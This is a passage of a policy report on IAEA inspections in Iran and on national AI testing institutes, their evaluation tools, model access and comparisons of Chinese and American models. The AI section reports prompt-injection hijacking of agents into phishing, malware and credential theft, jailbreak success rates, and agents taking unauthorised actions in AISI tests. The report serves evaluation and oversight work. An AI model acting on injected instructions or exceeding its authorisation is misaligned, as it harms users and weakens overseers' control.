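The sampling confirmed the part of the tip about processed uranium at an undeclared site, but a handful of particles could not confirm Netanyahu's figure of 15 kilograms. Israel still gained a finding by international inspectors, which other governments would believe more readily than a speech by Netanyahu.

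### Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian

The IAEA investigated three other undeclared sites. In 2020 inspectors took samples at Varamin and at a place called "Marivan", and again found processed uranium. They did not go back to Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, because Iran had razed it long before.

| Site | IAEA's assessment in 2025 | Samples | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Store for nuclear equipment and material, 2009–2018 | Processed uranium | Warehouses and scrap; sabotage |
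| Varamin | Pilot uranium conversion plant, 1999–2003 | Processed uranium | Sodium sulphate extraction; sabotage |
| Marivan | Explosives tests, 2003 | Processed uranium | Old mine, later used to defuse munitions |
| Lavisan-Shian | Neutron sources made with uranium metal, 2003 | None possible | City land cleared for a road |

In disputing the laptop file, Porter had questioned why Iran's defence ministry would want its own process for converting uranium. If the IAEA is right about Varamin, the people behind the weapons programme did have their own plant. The particles found there support that account, but they do not show that the laptop's two "green salt" diagrams are genuine.

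The IAEA believes that Iran fired four full-scale hemispherical implosion systems at Marivan in 2003. Inspectors found uranium there, so the IAEA's 2015 correction of the location mattered.

The IAEA also became more confident about Iran's work on neutron sources for a bomb, after downgrading some of its evidence in 2015. In 2025 it judged that Iran had drilled and processed uranium metal for these devices at least twice in 2003. The metal came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal made at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, and the IAEA could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or kept it.

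Much of the detail must come from documents, because a swipe sample cannot show who sorted the equipment from Varamin into 13 shipping containers or why they marked five of them "essential". Iran says the claim that these containers went to Turquzabad depends on a single poor satellite image. It also rejects photographs from Israel that supposedly show neutron detectors at Marivan. It says the IAEA raised several of these claims in its report without first showing Iran the evidence.

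The IAEA found processed uranium at three undeclared places in Iran and received no explanation it could accept. Those findings do not rely on the Israeli material, but the agency might never have sampled the three places without it. Israel has not joined the NPT, so it can direct the inspectors' attention to Iran without accepting comparable inspections at home.

### The May 2025 report and the Board's finding

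In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of the undeclared material, and the Secretariat delivered it on 31 May 2025. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), the assessment took into account all the safeguards-relevant information the agency had. The Secretariat concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no credible sign that such a programme was still running.

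Iran argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015 and that the IAEA was now relying on fabrications from a government that had killed Iranian scientists. Grossi, who had succeeded Amano in December 2019, answered the first point in an October 2026 letter, writing that the recent resolutions dealt with possible undeclared material the agency had identified since 2020, not the questions in the 2015 assessment. This answer is reasonable, because the Board could not have closed a case in 2015 about samples taken later.

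On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Board based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material, and did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States hit three of them on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors.

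The dates do not show that the Board's finding caused the attack. Israel had been planning a strike for months, and President Trump had reportedly blocked one in April, according to The Express Tribune. Whether or not the finding influenced the timing, Israel could use it to defend its decision in public, much as the United States and Britain had used Richard Butler's report on Iraq in 1998.

### Who leaked to whom?

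In the same weeks, Iran and the IAEA accused each other over confidential documents. Iran's intelligence minister said his agents had seized thousands of Israeli papers, many about Israel's nuclear programme, but he produced no evidence, according to UNN's *Iran claims to have obtained documents of Israel's nuclear program*. An unnamed source then told Iran's Fars news agency that the papers included Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA, which had reached Israeli intelligence. The report, carried by IFP News, repeated an older claim that the IAEA had disclosed the names of Iranian scientists who were later assassinated.

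The first documents Iran's side published do not support this. Israel Hayom's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes a request by Israel's ambassador to the IAEA to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, and emails between the ambassador and a man called Ali about a conference panel. The Iranian outlet said Ali worked for the IAEA but offered no proof. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper with no wish to help Iran, but even on the Iranian reading, the request shows only that an ambassador asked to meet another diplomat.

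Grossi said the seized papers probably concerned Israel's Soreq research centre, which the IAEA inspects. That may explain what Iran had obtained, but it does not address the allegation about Iran's letters. A published copy of one of those letters, with some sign of how it reached Israel, would have been much stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing. The deaths of the scientists prove little about the IAEA, because Israel could have learned their names from informers, their publications or, after 2018, the archive.

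The IAEA formally made its own accusation in the May 2025 report, saying it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Albright and colleagues write that these included questions inspectors were planning to ask. An official who had those questions could prepare answers, or clear a building before inspectors asked to see it. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened at any particular site.

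Grossi told reporters that the episode dated back a few years and that the agency could determine "with all clarity" that Iran had the agency's documents, according to IFP News' *IAEA says Iran obtaining agency’s documents is ‘bad’, shows poor collaboration*. Asked whether these were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed on, he said no and added that the IAEA had received documents from member states and made its own assessments. His answer leaves open whether a government also supplied the evidence that Iran had the documents. Iran called the accusation slander and demanded that the IAEA withdraw it.

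| Alleged leak | Public evidence | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| From the IAEA to Iran | A formal IAEA finding, with the proof unpublished | Asserted by the IAEA, denied by Iran |
| From the IAEA to Israel: letters and names | An anonymous source and unrelated correspondence | Alleged only |

Neither charge is as well supported as the claim that American spies used UNSCOM. The IAEA's case is stronger than Iran's because the agency recognised its own documents and made the accusation in its own name.

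Distrust deprived the IAEA of inspectors even where nobody had proved a leak. After Britain, France and Germany sponsored a resolution against Iran, it withdrew its acceptance of some inspectors from those countries, as safeguards agreements allow. Iran said it could not be expected to trust such inspectors fully, and that the IAEA's Iran office still had 125 inspectors. The IAEA complained that it was losing experienced people. Iran acted mainly in retaliation, so the loss had more to do with its distrust of the three governments than with fear of any particular leak.

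### Inspections between two wars

On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Xinhua does not list leaks among the reasons, so it is hard to attribute the suspension to the alleged leaks. Grossi insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

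Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's enriched uranium, including its quantity and location, before each regular Board meeting. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

The United States, which had bombed three of Iran's nuclear facilities that June, sits on the Board. Israel is not one of the Board's 35 members, but it belongs to the IAEA, and the reports go to member states. If inspectors found the uranium and Grossi did as the Board had asked, both attackers could learn where it was without a leak. News agencies also usually see confidential reports on the day they go out.

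The Associated Press reported that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into each of its undamaged facilities at least once, except for an unfinished power plant, but into none of the bombed ones. The IAEA had to rely on commercial satellite images for the bombed sites. These showed vehicles regularly using the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying.

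On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. In June Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, with IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement. Three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum over.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, by a vote of 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its IAEA payments, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

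The referral stemmed from uranium particles that Iran had never explained. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the finding of a breach predated the wars, and that access to bombed sites had since become a second dispute. A 2018 tip about a warehouse thus contributed to a formal referral eight years later. The referral will probably bring no new penalty, because Russia and China can veto one. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reported that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility".

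### The reward and the November 2026 report

In early November 2026 the US military offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran told the IAEA in writing that nobody must disclose, misuse or exploit what the agency knew about Iranian nuclear work. On 12 November the IAEA promised in writing to protect all confidential information, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

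Iran did not allege that anyone at the IAEA had tried to claim the reward. But an inspector who had just counted containers in a damaged tunnel would have information that the United States was openly offering to buy. The IAEA can limit who reads the inspector's report and dismiss anyone who sells it, but it cannot control the size of the reward. Iran has no good way to check that the agency is keeping its promise of confidentiality.

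The IAEA sent out its next report on Iran the following day. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version on an Iranian news site, gives much of the supposedly confidential text. The agency could not conclude that all of Iran's declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted any. The IAEA estimated that before the June 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It did not know how much had survived, or the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors had been due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Since the second war began, its inspectors had been able to work only at the Bushehr power plant.

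Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while Trump was threatening further attacks. Its mission in Vienna also said on 18 November that information from inspectors could help an attacker choose targets. The Jewish Press's *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) answered that openness is the surest protection against attack. Iran can reply that inspectors regularly visited Natanz and Fordow before June 2025, and that the United States bombed both. But secrecy is also dangerous for Iran, because the governments deciding whether to attack again must now rely more on their spies and may assume the worst about whatever the spies cannot see.

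At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this confused the victim with the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere, but that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks (Savage Minds, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

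Grossi has suggested returning to the Cairo procedures and says he is ready to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns, but he would still have to tell the Board where the uranium is.

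## National AI testing institutes: whose tools, models and questions

AI has no international inspectorate yet, but several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. Two of the most active are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each works for its own government, but AISI needs American companies to let it test their models, and CAISI relies on British software for many of its tests.

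### What an AI evaluation needs

An AI evaluation needs a set of tasks, software to give them to the model, computing power, a grader and access to the model. In PortBench, a test that CAISI built, the model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. Software gives the model the task, runs the model's commands and keeps a log. The new program's grade depends on how many hidden checks it passes. Another AI model often does the grading when there is no clear right answer, as when testers want to know whether a reply would help a criminal.

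In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The suppliers in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) included a British institute and one of the American companies whose models it used for comparison:

| Part of the test | Where CAISI got it |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Its own staff, Carnegie Mellon University, OpenAI and others |
| Software for agent tests | AISI |
| Computing power | Cloud services |
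| Grading | Answer keys, hidden checks and AI models |
| Chinese models | Public downloads |
| American models | Cloud services, with some safety filters switched off |

When CAISI (2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two of the nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) came from OpenAI. This looks like a conflict of interest, but GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by only 5 and 7 percentage points on those two, against 34 points on CAISI's own benchmark, PortBench. If OpenAI's benchmarks favoured its own model, they did so much less than CAISI's did.

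CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret because developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the answers to a public test. But outsiders can't check whether a secret task is fair or contains an error. The developer of a model that scores badly has to take CAISI's word for the result, much as Iran had to respond to documents it had seen only as slides.

### British software in American tests

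UK AISI made its testing software, Inspect, freely available in May 2024, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A tester supplies a dataset of tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them and which tools it may use, and selects a scorer. UK AISI also offers a library of ready-made evaluations, including most of the benchmarks that leading developers report.

CAISI uses Inspect's standard agent for multi-step tests. The agent is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The American government's published scores for Chinese models therefore depend partly on choices that British engineers made.

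CAISI's dependence on AISI for Inspect is fairly safe. Inspect's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so CAISI could keep using its existing copy if AISI stopped helping. It can also run the software on its own machines without sending AISI the results. The greater danger is that a flaw in Inspect could affect every institute that uses it, and their results would still agree. Outsiders can look for such flaws in the code, which they could not do with a sealed device.

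Test results depend on settings as well as code. CAISI notes that the scores it measures on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, tend to be lower than those other testers report. It thinks this is probably because of its instructions to the model, the software around the model and its limit on how much text the model may process.

CAISI sets that limit in weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Each token the model writes counts in full, and each token it reads counts at 2%, plus another 23% if it is new. For example, a model might write 200,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which only 500,000 are new because it rereads its notes at every step. Its total would be 200,000 + 200,000 + 115,000, or 515,000, which is over CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A model that reread less would still have tokens left to finish the same task.

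The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. In early July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for the same model. The 2.6-point difference is almost three times the margin CAISI had stated (0.9 points), and neither publication explains it. The difference is too small to change the ranking of the models, but it could matter if a treaty set a legal limit at a particular score.

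Inspect also changes often. Its package listing, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), shows a release on 26 September 2026 and still classes the software as beta. Institutes that want to compare results need to record which version they used.

### Joint tests in the international network

AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have tested several models together, mainly to see whether teams in different countries get comparable results from the same test. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists led the first trial on Meta's Llama 3.1.

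Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test, which measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers translated about 6,000 prompts and used ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. They tested Mistral Large, a French model, and Google's Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. People and an AI model both graded the answers.

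The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language. An institute that worked only in English would have missed both problems. The network could find them because its members had speakers of the other languages who could check the translations and grades.

The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. The testers used tasks from public benchmarks and aimed more to improve their methods than to rank models. They found that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is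 attacking them.

The United States, whose companies make most of the leading models, is not among the participants that the Australian government lists for the second test or that *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) lists for the third. It has kept some ties to the network, since NIST has publicised the network's list of good practices for measuring AI.

The second test used only open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so each institute could download the same model and run it without asking for permission. For the most powerful closed models, each government has had to negotiate its own access.

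### Levels of access

The lowest level of model access is what any customer has. A tester can ask questions and read the answers, but the developer's safety filters may block the most important tests. Access before release gives a government more influence, because the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch.

To find out what a model could do for someone who got round its filters, testers need the developer to turn them off. CAISI tested the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and of GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards disabled. These safeguards are separate programs that monitor what goes into and comes out of a model. CAISI left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so the tests may still have understated what the models could do.

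A tester has more control when it has the model's weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers that it controlled, rather than using Z.ai's own service. Z.ai therefore could not record CAISI's secret questions, give it a specially prepared version or take the model back. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, which could in principle expose its questions to the companies that run them. A contract can forbid those companies to look at the questions, but the tester may be unable to check that they comply.

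Even with the weights, CAISI needed some help from Z.ai, the Chinese developer. It used Z.ai's instructions for the mathematics tests because scores were 5–10% lower without them. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. A tester who skipped these steps could mistake a set-up error for a weakness in the model.

### Access to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

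In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. AISI tested it that month and found it was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

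Other European governments had to rely on what Anthropic and the British told them. Germany's cybersecurity agency had learned how the model worked from conversations with Anthropic but had not been able to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access. But OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported.

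A developer can have good reasons to refuse access. Each additional tester of a model that can break into computers might misuse it or lose a password. The Commission's spokesperson gave no details when a journalist asked how it would keep such access secure. But the developer decides which governments are safe enough, and those it turns down have no independent way to judge the model.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, and they then spent months arguing over the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The US government made access harder in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order also covered Anthropic's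 own foreign employees, according to a company post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic responded by disabling the two models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

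The order, as worded in the text Anthropic published, made no exception for foreign governments, so it would have covered British and European testers. An institute on good terms with a developer can still lose access because of a US government decision. ENISA finally got Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1.

Britain didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern in the British government and in AISI.

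In August AISI's testers had caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. The timing is the only public evidence that this criticism led to Anthropic's refusal a few weeks later. OpenAI, whose agents had also done badly in the tests, still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that week. Anthropic may also have been cautious because of the American restrictions in June. Still, an institute that depends on invitations has reason to worry about how developers will react to its criticism, whether or not any of them ever punishes it.

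ENISA got access to Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it on 3 September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. The wait was much shorter than for Mythos, but access still came too late to influence OpenAI's decision to start the release. Most of the terms on which governments tested these models are not public, including what each tester could publish and whether the developer saw the results first.

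### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Commission has legal powers that AISI lacks over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind popular chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand documents from developers (Article 91), evaluate the models itself (Article 92) and require corrective measures (Article 93).

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has obeyed the law, or to investigate a serious risk at European level. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's online interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

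It is unclear whether ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through this power. Clubic links the access to Article 55 of the Act, but that article sets out the duties of developers of the riskiest models, including running their own evaluations. Anthropic had also offered access in May, before the Commission could enforce the Act. The prospect of enforcement may have sped up the September handover, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

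The Act covers only models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a company might escape it by keeping its most dangerous model out of Europe. American and European law could also conflict. If the Commission's new powers had been in force during the June restrictions and it had demanded access to Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to defy either the American order or the European demand. A fine of 3% might seem small compared with the penalties for breaking American export controls.

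The Commission also needs a way to judge what it finds once it has access. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena wants a public classification that would make developers disclose these choices without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare companies, though a company could describe its choices fully and still choose badly. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where they could observe some of these decisions.

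### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments also choose what to test and how to present it. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in the AI systems of "adversaries". CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

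The security tests gave the clearest results. In one, CAISI tried to hijack agents working for a user by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed these instructions 12 times as often on average as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

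A gap of 86 percentage points is too large for ordinary grading errors to explain, but the ratio between the two rates is less reliable. If the grader wrongly counted 5% of refusals as answers and made no other mistakes, the true rates would be about 94% and 3%, making DeepSeek about 30 times as likely to answer instead of 12. The conclusion that R1-0528 was far easier to jailbreak holds either way.

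The capability results were more mixed than the statement that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, issued with them. He said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI later published a table of eight of the benchmarks with CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It allows a closer comparison:

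| American model | Benchmarks on which it beat DeepSeek V3.1 | Benchmarks on which V3.1 beat it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 0 |
| Opus 4 | 5 | 3 |
| gpt-oss | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on every test, by more than 30 points on one cyber test but by less than one point on a test of general knowledge. Lutnick's statement was true of the best American model in cyber work. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models with open weights, on everything except the two cyber tests. The comparison with gpt-oss is also not quite fair, because it is a much smaller model, but it shows how much the verdict depends on which model is chosen to represent the United States.

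The cost comparison depended on a similar choice. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but this was based on a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average at similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. A model's price matters to customers but has little to do with its safety.

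### The test for Chinese state narratives

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked their answers against a list of claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* puts the number of questions at 190. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading claims as the American models did.

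CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with a larger set of questions and published scores by language. Each score is the average percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that the model agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and was almost uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have made it look much less censored than Chinese readers would find it.

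The test is useful to people who use a model to learn about Chinese politics, but it checks only for Chinese government propaganda. An American model that repeated false claims by the US government would lose no marks. CAISI can therefore conclude that Chinese models are more likely to repeat Chinese official claims, but not that American models are politically neutral.

An international body could ask the same kind of question about every government, using lists of false official claims that specialists from several countries had agreed on. The specialists would probably argue for a long time over what to include. The body could instead leave the subject out and concentrate on dangerous abilities, but it would miss a kind of influence that many users care about.

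### Critics and replies

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that CAISI had found no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and thought the US government wanted to protect its companies from open models that anyone could use.

He was right that the tests did not show DeepSeek spying on anyone. The agents that stole login details did so for CAISI's simulated attackers, and CAISI did not claim that DeepSeek had designed them to. But a model can be easy to hijack without containing a backdoor, so his objection does not refute the main security finding. One supporter quoted by Axios said the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert and more likely to push the party's claims.

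The charge of political bias is stronger against the choice of models and the wording. The Trump administration told CAISI whose models to examine and described them as coming from adversaries before CAISI had tested any. The label also reached readers who never saw the scores, through coverage such as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025), which reported near the top that Chinese models had been called "adversary AI". An inspectorate that used CAISI's numbers could leave out Lutnick's statement, but it would still have no equivalent numbers on the political bias of American models.

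### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI continued to test Chinese models, and its later results were not uniformly bad for them:

| Model and date of publication | Less favourable finding | More favourable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Highly censored in Chinese | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
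| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Never refused to develop cyberattacks in ten tasks | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Well behind the best American models in cyberattacks | Better than GLM-5.2 at the same tasks |

CAISI published the DeepSeek V4 cost result even though it reversed the headline finding from 2025. It also explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini because this was the only American model that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. The published evaluations of V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no test for state narratives and no statement like Lutnick's.

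To reach the figure of eight months, CAISI assumes that each model has a single level of ability, that each task has a single level of difficulty, and that the gap between the two determines the model's chance of success. It then estimates the levels that best fit thousands of results. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

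DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, one in science and all three in mathematics. Opus 4.6 scored higher on the other five, by as much as 17 points. A single overall score doesn't show this pattern, and the score depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, so the only abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. Equal weighting is a reasonable choice, but a tester who gave mathematics more weight would have found a smaller gap between the two models.

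In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 appeared about level with models only two months old. The company chose which benchmarks to report, and a developer naturally prefers the ones that suit its model. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good defence against this kind of selection, but those benchmarks may still have happened to suit American models.

An institute's choice of words can also affect how readers understand its results. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models had the same score on one cyber test, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7%, which another writer could have called a large gain.

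The GLM-5.2 report also shows that CAISI left the American companies' filters on in the safeguards tests but added none to the Chinese models. It wanted to match how people would use each model, and someone who downloads GLM-5.2 may well run it without filters. The results are a fair guide for that person, but a poorer guide to whether Chinese engineers train their models less carefully, because they compare American models with filters to Chinese models without them. CAISI also warns that people who download a model can remove the refusals its developer trained into it, so the model may be easier to misuse than its scores suggest.

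Because AISI took part, the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 carried the names of two governments. The two institutes tested the model on the same simulated network attack that AISI had used on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best two publicly released models.

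The joint assessment is better than an American one, because British staff could object to a mistake or a slanted sentence. But the two institutes worked together and their governments are close allies, so it is not independent corroboration in the intelligence sense. A Chinese or Brazilian team that repeated the attack with its own software would provide a stronger check.

### A Chinese evaluation of American and Chinese models

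In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the Chinese government, published its own assessment of leading models from both countries. It covered seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

The laboratory sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones according to how close they came to an unacceptable risk. None reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most of them on biological and chemical risks. None reached yellow for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

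The laboratory examined whether any model was dangerous, whereas CAISI's headline findings in 2025 were about which country was ahead. The laboratory's approach made it easier to present American and Chinese models as a common problem. But none of the laboratory's seven categories covers political censorship, the subject on which Chinese models did badly in CAISI's tests. A laboratory in Shanghai would find it hard to publish such a test even if its researchers wanted to.

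It also has a conflict of interest that CAISI does not, because it develops its own AI models. It set the yellow and red lines itself, and with a lower threshold, the same answers might have put some models in a worse zone.

The two evaluations can't show which country's models are safer, since they used different models, tasks and thresholds. Each institution could run the other's tests on both countries' open-weight models without a developer's permission. They would first have to share their private tasks, which would let each country's developers train on the other's tasks.

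## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

No international AI inspectorate exists as of late November 2026. The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market, but nobody has a worldwide right of access to American and Chinese developers' models. The American and Chinese governments have not announced any exchange of their institutes' private tests. Researchers have written detailed plans for checking compliance with an international AI agreement. In the most complete plan, the United States and China would supply the key inspectors and much of the intelligence, although their companies would need the most inspection.

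### What governments have agreed so far

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from 37 countries, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, but its role is scientific rather than regulatory, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. It cannot make a company hand over a model. Neither the panel nor the governments that discussed its report in Geneva that month have announced a shared testing programme.

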